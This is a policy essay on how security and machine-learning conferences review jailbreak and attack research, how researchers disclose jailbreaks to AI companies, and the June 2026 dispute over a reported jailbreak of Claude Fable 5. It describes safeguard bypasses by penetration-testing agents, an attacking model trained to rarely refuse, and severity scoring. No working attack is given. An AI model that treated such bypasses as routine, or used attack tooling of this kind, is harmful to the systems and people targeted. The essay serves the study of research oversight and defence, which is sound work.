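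The best argument for a compulsory ethics section is that the authors who most need to write one won't if it is voluntary. One interviewee said the worst problems occur in papers by people who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said that writing such a section helped them think about their research. The requirement also adds little burden, because USENIX gave authors an extra page and a harmless project needs only a few sentences. Over time, the sections could show newcomers how others have dealt with similar problems.

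Opponents reply that the rule burdens everyone, although few submissions have ever raised serious concerns. Six interviewees thought that some kinds of work, such as cryptography or the analysis of code on one's own computer, did not need a full ethics discussion. USENIX took the opposite view, reasoning that ethics matters to every paper at a conference about practical applications.

Another complaint is that requiring an ethics section produces empty text. Two junior researchers admitted to copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. One senior researcher compared the rule to strict password policies, which made passwords less secure by leading people to reuse them. An interviewee in the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues feared that routine statements would make readers take all ethics sections less seriously.

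Copied text is a drawback of the rule, but not a decisive one. An author who pastes in a paragraph has at least learned that the conference cares about ethics, and a reviewer can ask for a better one. It would be more worrying if reviewers came to treat a fluent statement as evidence of careful thought, since a language model can now write a convincing stakeholder analysis in seconds.

Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the requirement with clear exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions: who is affected, how, what they did to reduce harm, and why they went ahead. They could then certify that their paper didn't need a longer discussion. This seems a sensible compromise, because everyone would have to consider ethics but cryptographers wouldn't have to write a full page about it.

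By the time they presented the paper in November 2026, USENIX had moved in the opposite direction. Its preliminary call for 2027, issued in July, strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. USENIX now expects ordinary projects with established methods to need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or serious risks. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference can ask authors for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

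The change may matter less for jailbreak papers than it appears to. A team that attacks commercial chatbots knows that reviewers will have questions and has good reason to answer them in advance. The loss will be greater for papers whose authors see no ethical issue, such as one presenting a tool for finding software flaws that would serve criminals equally well. Reviewers will now have to spot the problem without a statement from the authors.

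Both studies are limited by the involvement of people who help run these procedures. Tadayoshi Kohno, who co-wrote the 2025 study, had a chairing role on USENIX Security's ethics committees for 2025 and 2026. Ben Stock, who co-wrote the 2026 study, co-chaired the conference's 2026 edition. Their experience makes the studies better informed, and both papers report plenty of criticism, but an outsider might have asked more often whether the committees prevent any harm, which neither study measured.

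### Late review and missed flags

The committees' most obvious weakness is that they see only finished research, so they can do little about harm from the experiments. They also have limited influence over what authors publish, because USENIX lets authors post a preprint while the paper is under review.

Committees also depend on reviewers to send them papers. A reviewer who is interested in how an attack works may not think about who else could use it, and one with 20 papers to read has little time to do so. Even when someone does notice a problem, as with the kernel study, the other reviewers may not follow it up. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that RECs should check a random sample of papers that nobody flagged. This would take little work and would give the conferences their first estimate of how much they miss.

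Review is also inconsistent between conferences. One interviewee recalled a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. The study gives no details of the paper, but nothing in the system would prevent this. Authors routinely send a rejected paper to the next conference, which may have different rules and reviewers who don't know about the earlier decision. Half of the interviewees also complained that the same conference changed its guidelines from year to year.

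### Proposals for earlier and more consistent review

A single ethics committee for all four conferences would at least stop authors from shopping around for a favourable review. Interviewees rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average, though Hantke and colleagues had told them to ignore feasibility. Several doubted it was practical, because the conferences work to tight deadlines, different organisations manage them, and it is unclear who would pay for a joint committee or answer for its decisions. Some suggested that a joint body could write common principles and leave individual papers to each conference.

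That would make decisions more consistent, but not earlier. Under pre-registration, researchers submit their plan for review before they start, as many medical researchers already do. Florian Hantke and others proposed this for security research in 2024, in a study of how researchers scan other people's servers. It would suit some kinds of attack research better than others. A team can't describe a jailbreak it hasn't found yet, but it can say in advance which services it will test, how many requests it will send, what it will do with dangerous answers and when it will warn the companies.

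Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues (2024) proposed federated review boards to carry out ethics review at an early stage, building on pre-registration. Boards at several institutions could pool the technical knowledge that a single university's IRB often lacks. They might also help researchers who have no board at all. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found nine papers from 2024 whose authors had wanted a board's approval but had no access to one, and their interviewees described the same difficulty in companies and outside the United States.

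Interviewees in both studies liked the idea of a body to advise researchers while they were still designing a project. Three of the junior researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues wanted to consult an REC early, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no time for it. One interviewee in the earlier study said everybody agreed such a body would help, but nobody knew how to start it or persuade people to staff it.

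Two senior researchers recalled that a conference had tried something similar, a service that let authors ask about the ethics of their work. It closed because few people used it, partly because the authors who most needed advice were unlikely to think about ethics beforehand. The junior researchers' interest suggests that better publicity might have helped, but any voluntary service will have trouble reaching a team that sees nothing to ask about. Compulsory review of every plan would reach that team, but it would also give thousands more documents to reviewers who already struggle with the papers.

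## Ethics flags at ICLR and NeurIPS

Researchers also submit attack papers to machine learning conferences, which receive far more submissions than security conferences do. The three main ones are NeurIPS, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Reviewers at all three can flag a paper on ethical grounds, but a flag rarely leads to rejection, and authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Researchers who traced 446 flagged ICLR papers to later versions found changes to the methods or procedures in question in only 17%. That figure probably understates what ethics review achieves, and it covers every kind of ethical concern, not just attack research.

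### From checklist to decision

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one. Authors state whether they followed the conference's Code of Ethics, discussed possible harm to society and set up safeguards for any model with a high risk of misuse. They also answer the IRB question, which they can mark "not applicable" for most attack papers. Answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection.

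ICLR and ICML rely more on what authors choose to write. ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics section that does not count towards the page limit. ICML's *Research Ethics* calls for a thoughtful discussion of risks directly associated with the work, but authors need not fully cover speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

Several peer reviewers then assess each paper, and an area chair oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The three conferences ask reviewers about ethics in different ways.

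| Conference | What authors provide | What a reviewer with a concern reports | Who handles the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Compulsory checklist | Which of eight areas it falls into, such as "Safety and security" | Ethics reviewers advise; the programme committee decides |
| ICLR | Optional ethics section | That the paper may violate the Code of Ethics, and why | The area chair, with the programme chairs and ethics board |
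| ICML | Discussion of directly associated risks | What expertise an ethics reviewer would need, and the details | Ethics reviewers; programme chairs take plagiarism and other integrity cases |

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July. Authors see the reviewers' comments and can reply. The NeurIPS (2026) *Main Track Handbook* does not allow ethics reviewers to reject a paper, but it allows the programme chairs to do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. When this happened in the past, the conference gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

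At ICLR, a flagged paper may never reach an ethics specialist. In 2023 the programme chairs reviewed all 190 flagged papers and decided which to pass to the ethics committee. If the concern was potential bias in a method or model, they handled the paper themselves unless the system had been deployed or could cause immediate harm. ICLR reported that the committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail.

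### Applying the NeurIPS code to a jailbreak paper

Several clauses of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics apply to attack research. Researchers should consider whether someone could foreseeably misuse their technology to injure or kill people. If an application could create security vulnerabilities, they should recommend or implement protection against them. They should also say whether their approach could help someone commit fraud or harassment. Authors who expose a vulnerability in a system should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

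Suppose a NeurIPS reviewer receives the hypothetical university study, in which a team jailbroke commercial chatbots with questions about biological weapons. The disclosure clause is the easiest to apply, because she can ask whether the team reported its jailbreaks to each company in the way the company requests. The clause is less helpful when a company has no reporting procedure, whereas USENIX Security's broader duty to warn whoever can fix the flaw would still apply.

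Misuse is plainly foreseeable in this study, so the reviewer can ask what the saved answers contain, who has access to them and whether the team has developed a defence. The checklist guidelines suggest, but do not require, "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as one way to reduce harm. A defence described in a paper protects people only once a company adopts it.

The NeurIPS rules on releasing material leave a gap for attack code. The checklist's question about safeguards covers risky models, and its guidance adds scraped datasets, so a team that releases only attack code could answer "not applicable". NeurIPS also expects every paper to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, but it does not require code. The team could therefore have kept its code private and described the method in the paper, but by the time a reviewer suggests this, the code has been online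 with the preprint for months.

NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". If reviewers took this clause literally, it would rule out much adversarial research, since a working jailbreak could facilitate illegal activity. The conference evidently doesn't interpret it so strictly, because its checklist guidelines treat attacks as work that authors can publish alongside defences. But a reviewer who dislikes attack research could cite the clause against almost any paper on the subject.

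The reviewer must also decide whether to ask for an ethics review. NeurIPS tells reviewers to request one when they are unsure and to take clear problems straight to the area chair. It counts a paper's failure to discuss the dual-use implications of its method as a clear problem, so the ethics reviewers may never see the paper if the team ignores misuse. If the team does discuss misuse but the reviewer can't tell whether the saved answers are dangerous, she should select "Safety and security". The ethics reviewer may not be able to tell either, unless the conference has recruited a biologist.

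At ICML she would have more trouble choosing a category. The only example under "Privacy and Security" concerns personal data. She could choose "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", for which the example is weapons, or "Other" on the reviewer form.

The ICLR code requires researchers to tell the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy a system, about the system's limitations and potential problems. This duty could cover a jailbreak, but the code doesn't explain how to apply it to attacks on other people's products. The conference last reviewed the code in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

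### Missed papers and mistaken flags

NeurIPS tried out ethics review in 2020 and expanded it the following year, when reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) write in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers wanted to make authors reflect rather than police them. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected another on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

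Bengio and colleagues wrote that one common problem was researchers attacking publicly deployed systems without adequately informing the organisation concerned before publication. They did not report how many papers had this problem.

Whether a paper got a flag depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment that year, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. That overlap is still larger than the 0.6 or so papers expected if reviewers had flagged at random.

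Many flags also seem to have been mistaken. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Some peer reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. The next year, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that, of 115 flags for which the reviewer had not chosen a category, the organisers found no apparent problem in 103.

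Reviewers of papers on language processing make similar mistakes. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that a substantial number of flags concern only a missing section or an incomplete checklist. The guidelines ask reviewers to give a reason for each flag, whereas the 2022 NeurIPS form only let them choose a category.

The NeurIPS organisers searched submissions for words associated with earlier problems, such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", to find papers that reviewers had missed. Such a search would miss most attack papers. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and bias and 34 in privacy and security, although peer reviewers flagged more papers for privacy and security than for discrimination and bias.

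### What authors changed after a flag

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) checked whether authors act on an ethics flag after ICLR rejects their paper. Few people had checked this before. ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and found ethics flags on 2,498 papers. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The public records for 2021 did not include flags. Some of the increase reflects the conference's growth. ICLR had 3,422 submissions in 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, and reported more than 7,000 in 2024.

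Of the flagged ICLR papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. To find later versions, Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for similar titles, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and kept the 446 pairs they were confident came from the same project.

For each pair, four researchers manually identified the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

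| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible relating to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as the discussion of harms or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, release or access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1% |

For 76 papers, or 17%, researchers had therefore changed something about the research itself. Some had obtained IRB review or removed information that identified people. Others had added safety tests or changed who could get the data.

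To understand the authors' reasons, the researchers read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of outcomes. In 11 cases the research appeared to have changed, in 6 the relevant practice was already in place, and in 8 they saw no change. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often made concessions that they then left out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, so an author who wanted the paper accepted next time would naturally pay more attention to the technical criticisms.

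Nishi and colleagues also asked 25 authors for interviews, and three agreed. One thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a "coin flip". The third described review as "really about an editorial process", even though that author's team had done considerable new research, recruiting 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The interviews help explain how authors can separate the paper from the project, but three are too few to show how common that attitude is.

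### What the 17% figure leaves out

The study excludes the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR did not reject and the authors did not withdraw. Conferences have the most influence over papers they are about to accept, because they can require changes as a condition of acceptance. NeurIPS did this with eight papers in 2021, and ICLR with five in 2023. Nishi and colleagues thus measured the effect of flags on papers that the original reviewers could no longer influence.

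The researchers also found no later version of 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. That would be a much larger effect than a revision, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not detect it. Most of these papers probably disappeared for other reasons. About 44% of all flags came from the 2026 conference, so many authors had only a few months to produce a new version.

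Mistaken flags make the response look worse than it was, since authors have no reason to change their research if nothing is wrong with it. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue for 35% of flags. If the same share of the 446 flags were mistaken and none of those led to changes, the 76 papers with real changes would be about 26% of the remainder. That is still a low proportion, though the 35% figure comes from another conference.

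In some of the 83% of papers where the research did not change, authors may have done exactly what the reviewer asked. At NeurIPS in 2021, ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors reflect on an issue and discuss it in the paper. An author who followed that advice would count as having changed "mainly wording". Nishi and colleagues accept that such revisions can improve a paper, but they judge ethics review by whether it changes research, a more ambitious aim than the NeurIPS organisers had.

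Not every flag led to a proper ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority to flagged papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Withdrawn papers that year averaged 4.07, according to Paper Copilot, so many authors who withdrew flagged papers probably heard about the ethics concern only from the reviewer who raised it. They might have taken it more seriously if a specialist had confirmed it.

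The study could also overstate the effect of flags. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some of the 76 teams might have added a safety test without a flag. Comparing their papers with unflagged rejected papers would have helped separate the effect of the flag from ordinary revision. The study gives good evidence that a flag on a rejected paper usually makes little visible difference to the next version, but much weaker evidence about ethics review as a whole.

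Neither Nishi and colleagues nor the conferences report jailbreak papers separately. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 91 main-track papers for "privacy and security", but that category also includes concerns about personal data. It is therefore unknown whether researchers who write attack papers respond to flags more or less often than other researchers.

They might find it easier, since a team can warn a company or restrict access to its code without repeating any experiments. But these measures are much less useful once the attack has been public for months, so authors may see little point in them by the time they resubmit.

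### Carrying flags to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag. The authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the paper without telling the ordinary reviewers its previous venue or scores.

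This would help because two committees at the same conference seldom flag the same papers, so authors who ignore a concern have a good chance that nobody will raise it when they resubmit. For an attack paper, the new conference could check whether the team had warned the affected companies since the first rejection.

But conferences would carry forward mistaken flags too. If a third of flags have no basis, many teams would have to defend themselves repeatedly against a complaint that an ethics reviewer would have dismissed. Reviewers might also hesitate to raise a concern if they knew it would stay with the paper, and a hostile reviewer would have a new way to cause trouble. Conferences could avoid much of this by carrying forward only flags that an ethics reviewer has confirmed, but they would then need an ethics review of every flagged paper, including those they will reject anyway.

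If ICLR had given each of its 1,100 flagged papers in 2026 two ethics reviewers, the number NeurIPS aimed for in 2021, it would have needed 440 people reviewing five papers each. NeurIPS recruited 396 ethics reviewers in 2023. The Association for Computational Linguistics, in its *ethical review recommendations*, advises conferences to allow at least two to three weeks for ethics review, and every flag from another conference would add to the work in that period.

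Enforcement is also difficult. Anyone can look up an old flag at ICLR, but rejected papers from NeurIPS and ICML usually stay private, so a conference would have to trust the authors or exchange records with its competitors. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) proposed sharing data with related organisations, which might provide a channel. But that policy concerns misconduct, whereas a flag only means that a reviewer had a question. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because these could reveal who wrote it. The recommendation largely avoids this problem by keeping the history from ordinary reviewers, as long as the ethics reviewer does not reveal it.

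### Reviewing the plan first

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission before authors can submit the full paper. Reviewers could then question the data collection and experiments while the authors can still change them. This resembles the pre-registration that some security researchers have proposed, except that authors who skipped it could not submit a paper.

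An early review might have led the invented team to make a safer plan for the saved answers and delay publishing the code.

The workload would be much higher than at a security conference. NeurIPS had 21,575 main-track submissions and 20,518 reviewers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Even ten minutes on an early form for each paper would take about 3,600 hours. The chairs had already declined to let authors reply whenever an area chair raised a new issue, because doing so fairly would have added weeks to the timetable.

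Authors would also have to describe unfinished ideas to people who may be working on the same problem. Many authors don't know at the start which conference they will submit to, so the conferences would need to recognise each other's early reviews. Researchers who found a serious jailbreak by accident would need an exception, or they might have to wait for the next cycle to submit.

Limiting early review to risky projects would reduce the burden, but someone would have to identify those projects. Conferences could more easily start by finding attack papers at submission. Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2021 that NeurIPS search systematically for papers with common ethical problems instead of relying on reviewers to notice them. Attack papers are unusually easy to find this way because their titles or abstracts tend to include words such as "jailbreak". The conference could then ask each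 team whether it had told the affected companies and what it planned to release, while there might still be time to notify them or change the release.

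## Reporting jailbreaks to AI companies and governments

A conference can ask researchers who submit an attack paper whether they warned the affected companies, but by then most have decided whom to tell and what to release, usually without anyone else having a say. A survey of 54 papers on AI agents that hack computer systems found that half released code or attack prompts, and that none mentioned telling an AI company how the researchers had bypassed its model's safeguards. Reporting a flaw can also have consequences that researchers don't control. In June 2026, a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, helped prompt a US government order that took the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

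### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined papers that present working agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In these agents, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack. Anyone who obtains such an agent can use it on a system whose owner never agreed to a test, and connecting it to a better model makes it more dangerous.

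The researchers found 35 of the papers through Scopus, an index of mostly peer-reviewed work. They added 19 preprints that cited at least one of two influential early papers. All 54 appeared between 2023 and 2026. The survey did not cover studies that only jailbreak a chatbot, so its figures describe a related field.

Happe coded each paper on eleven points, such as whether it had an ethics section or restricted access to its code, and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also coded the papers from the same instructions, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

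| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the test environment from the agent | 49 | 91% |
| That someone could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Releasing the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Releasing attack prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
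| Telling the AI company how they did so | 0 | 0% |

No paper reported a review by an IRB. Happe and Cito thought nine should have considered one because they involved people or outside systems, or because the agent reached its target over the public internet. Four of the nine attacked only machines set up for the purpose, but an agent with internet access can attack other systems, as Irregular's did with a real company's website. A tenth paper mentioned an ethical screening that had found no need for IRB review. Happe and Cito judged that the question did not apply to the other 44.

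The only team that found a new flaw in ordinary software told the vendor. Three teams told AI companies about dangerous abilities they had seen in a model. But the nine teams that bypassed a model's safeguards seem to have treated the bypass as a routine step in making the agent work. This practice goes back to the two early papers, one of which Happe and Cito wrote themselves.

The survey counts only what researchers wrote down. Some may have emailed a company without mentioning it, so Happe and Cito describe the omissions as gaps in reporting. Most of the papers also predate the stricter conference rules of 2026. Happe and Cito doubt those rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a harm without doing anything about it. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged possible misuse, 24 reported no concrete measure against it.

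### What preprint servers check

Of the 19 preprints, 68% released code or prompts, compared with 40% of the 35 Scopus papers. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. The preprints also discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, and every paper that restricted its code for security reasons was a preprint. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers who skip peer review are more careless.

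Preprint servers have little influence on whether researchers report jailbreaks. Moderators at arXiv, which hosts most AI preprints, check whether a submission looks like genuine research and fits the archive's subjects. They do not peer-review it or routinely ask whether a company has been told about a jailbreak. The biology archive bioRxiv does screen submissions for material that might threaten health or biosecurity. A similar check for AI papers is possible, but it would miss the most dangerous material because authors usually put their code on a different site and only link to it.

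### Deciding whom to tell

Without an outside check, researchers apply their own standards. *AMT-X*, for example, was not shared with any companies beforehand because the type of weakness it measured was already known. This is reasonable up to a point, since every developer knows that people can jailbreak its models. But software companies have known about some types of flaw for decades and still want to hear when one is found in their product. A developer can also train a model against a specific example much more easily than against a general warning.

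In *ADVERSA* (2026), the independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley set an attacking model against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 conversations, 4 of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley focused on what to release, withholding the attack prompts and two of the five harmful goals but releasing the code, the conversation logs and the scores.

The release also includes the attacking model, which Owiredu-Ashley trained to rarely refuse to write an attack. Withholding old prompts offers limited protection if anyone can download a program that writes new ones. There is still a good case for releasing the model, because developers can use it to test their own models, and the paper presents this testing equipment as its main contribution. A reviewer might have suggested giving the model only to people with a reason to use it.

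### Why a jailbreak is hard to report like a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure works fairly well for ordinary software because the vendor can correct the faulty code before the researcher publishes. Since a jailbreak can't be fixed this way, an AI developer can instead train the model to refuse more often or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, but both can also block harmless requests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A researcher who has promised to wait for a fix may therefore find it hard to tell when one has arrived.

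The same jailbreak may work on many companies' models. The researcher then has to find the right contact at each company, and the first company to publish a fix may reveal the problem to attackers before the others have fixed it.

Nor does the industry agree on how serious a given jailbreak is. For software, vendors and researchers can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a flaw. Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, with advice from other companies. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and it runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

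| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The assessor adds up the scores and may then raise the level, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

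Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to it. But all the leading companies' models are improving at once. If several of them can do the same dangerous thing, a jailbreak of any one adds little and gets a low rating, even though attackers as a whole have become much more capable. Somebody would need to track this overall increase separately.

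The discoverability score also depends partly on what researchers do. A technique scores 0 on this criterion if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, while a published technique gets the maximum score. Publishing a jailbreak could therefore raise its official severity, which is probably appropriate but gives a company another argument for asking researchers to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds to reports, so a company would initially be rating flaws in its own product.

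### Reporting channels and safe harbours

Researchers can now send suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI runs a competition for jailbreaks of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. These programmes are useful, but each company decides what its own programme covers. The Fable programme, for instance, is for cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic's definition of cyber misuse leaves out most fraud.

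Government institutes are in a better position than ordinary researchers. Under agreements with Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it released them with earlier models. Anthropic could therefore change the product before the public used it.

An outsider without such an agreement often has to break an AI company's terms of service, which generally forbid users to get around safeguards. A company that detects an attempt may close the account, and it can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal because both send the same kind of request. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing an account or suing.

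In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in the public interest and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, because a suspension can end a study immediately and takes the company almost no effort.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. Under the proposal, companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer legal protection to researchers who followed the rules. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect, so that researchers would no longer have to find a contact at every company.

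A shared system would suit jailbreaks that work on many models, but it would collect the most dangerous ones in one place. Somebody would have to decide which companies could see a report, and whether to include small and foreign ones. The specialists who handle flaws in DNA-screening software have begun to solve this problem, but they deal with far fewer vendors. Safe harbours protect researchers from companies but do little for people the research might harm. The rules of conduct would have to protect those people, and would need to cover the attack, the saved answers and the release of code.

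### Openness and restraint

The case for publishing attacks rests on long experience with software. Anthropic endorses the security community's view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Publication alerts companies that the researchers did not contact and puts pressure on those that ignored them. It also lets other scientists check whether the attack works as described. Happe and Cito found some sign that researchers who release their code or prompts pay more attention to defence. Of the 27 papers that released either, 11 gave defenders at least some advice or took another measure against misuse, compared with 7 of the 27 that released neither.

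In software, the tradition is mostly to publish a flaw after the vendor has had a chance to fix it. It is less clear how this applies to a flaw that the vendor can only make rarer. In 39 of the 54 papers, researchers argued that their agent would relieve a shortage of skilled testers or make security testing available to more people, but an agent that lets unskilled people test a network also lets them attack it.

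The effects of a published agent also depend on future models. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make their own agent easier to abuse. A team may correctly judge its code harmless at publication because current models perform poorly, but the code could become harmful a year later.

For most jailbreak papers, it therefore seems reasonable to publish the finding and measurements promptly but withhold working code until the companies have had time to respond, with managed access for people who need to check it. However, outsiders can't judge how serious a finding is when material is withheld, and this problem became a national dispute in June 2026.

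### Four days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Anthropic's model Fable to identify flaws in code when its safeguards should have stopped it. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Fable had been public for only two days,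 so Anthropic probably had very little time to respond before the government knew.

Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

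Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had most likely used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear whether export controls apply at all because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply.

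### Who judged the finding

The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

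In a later, more detailed account, Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model the company tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

The best-known outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, that this was not a bypass, and that a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing software. She says Amazon's researchers used published code with known flaws and new code in which they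 had planted flaws. The planted flaws can't have been public knowledge, but finding them in a test exposed no real system.

Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls. The letter argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories used other models at work, so they were well placed to judge what those models could do. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues were defending Anthropic against a report they had not yet seen.

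| Who assessed the finding or the safeguards | Connection to the dispute | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it | People could get round Fable's safeguards |
| Anthropic | Made the model | A minor jailbreak with results that other models could match |
| Moussouris | Anthropic asked for her opinion | Ordinary defensive work |
| Administration officials | Imposed the controls | A serious security risk |
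| CAISI | Belongs to the Commerce Department | Safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |

No neutral body seems to have judged the finding before the government acted, or to have published a judgement afterwards. CAISI came closest, because it has the expertise and tested both the original safeguards and the new ones, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion, which was about the strength of the safeguards in general.

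The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether the jailbreak gave attackers something new. The company named the models it compared, so others can repeat at least part of the test. The government published no evidence for its more alarming description. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and it chose the only outsider who saw the report.

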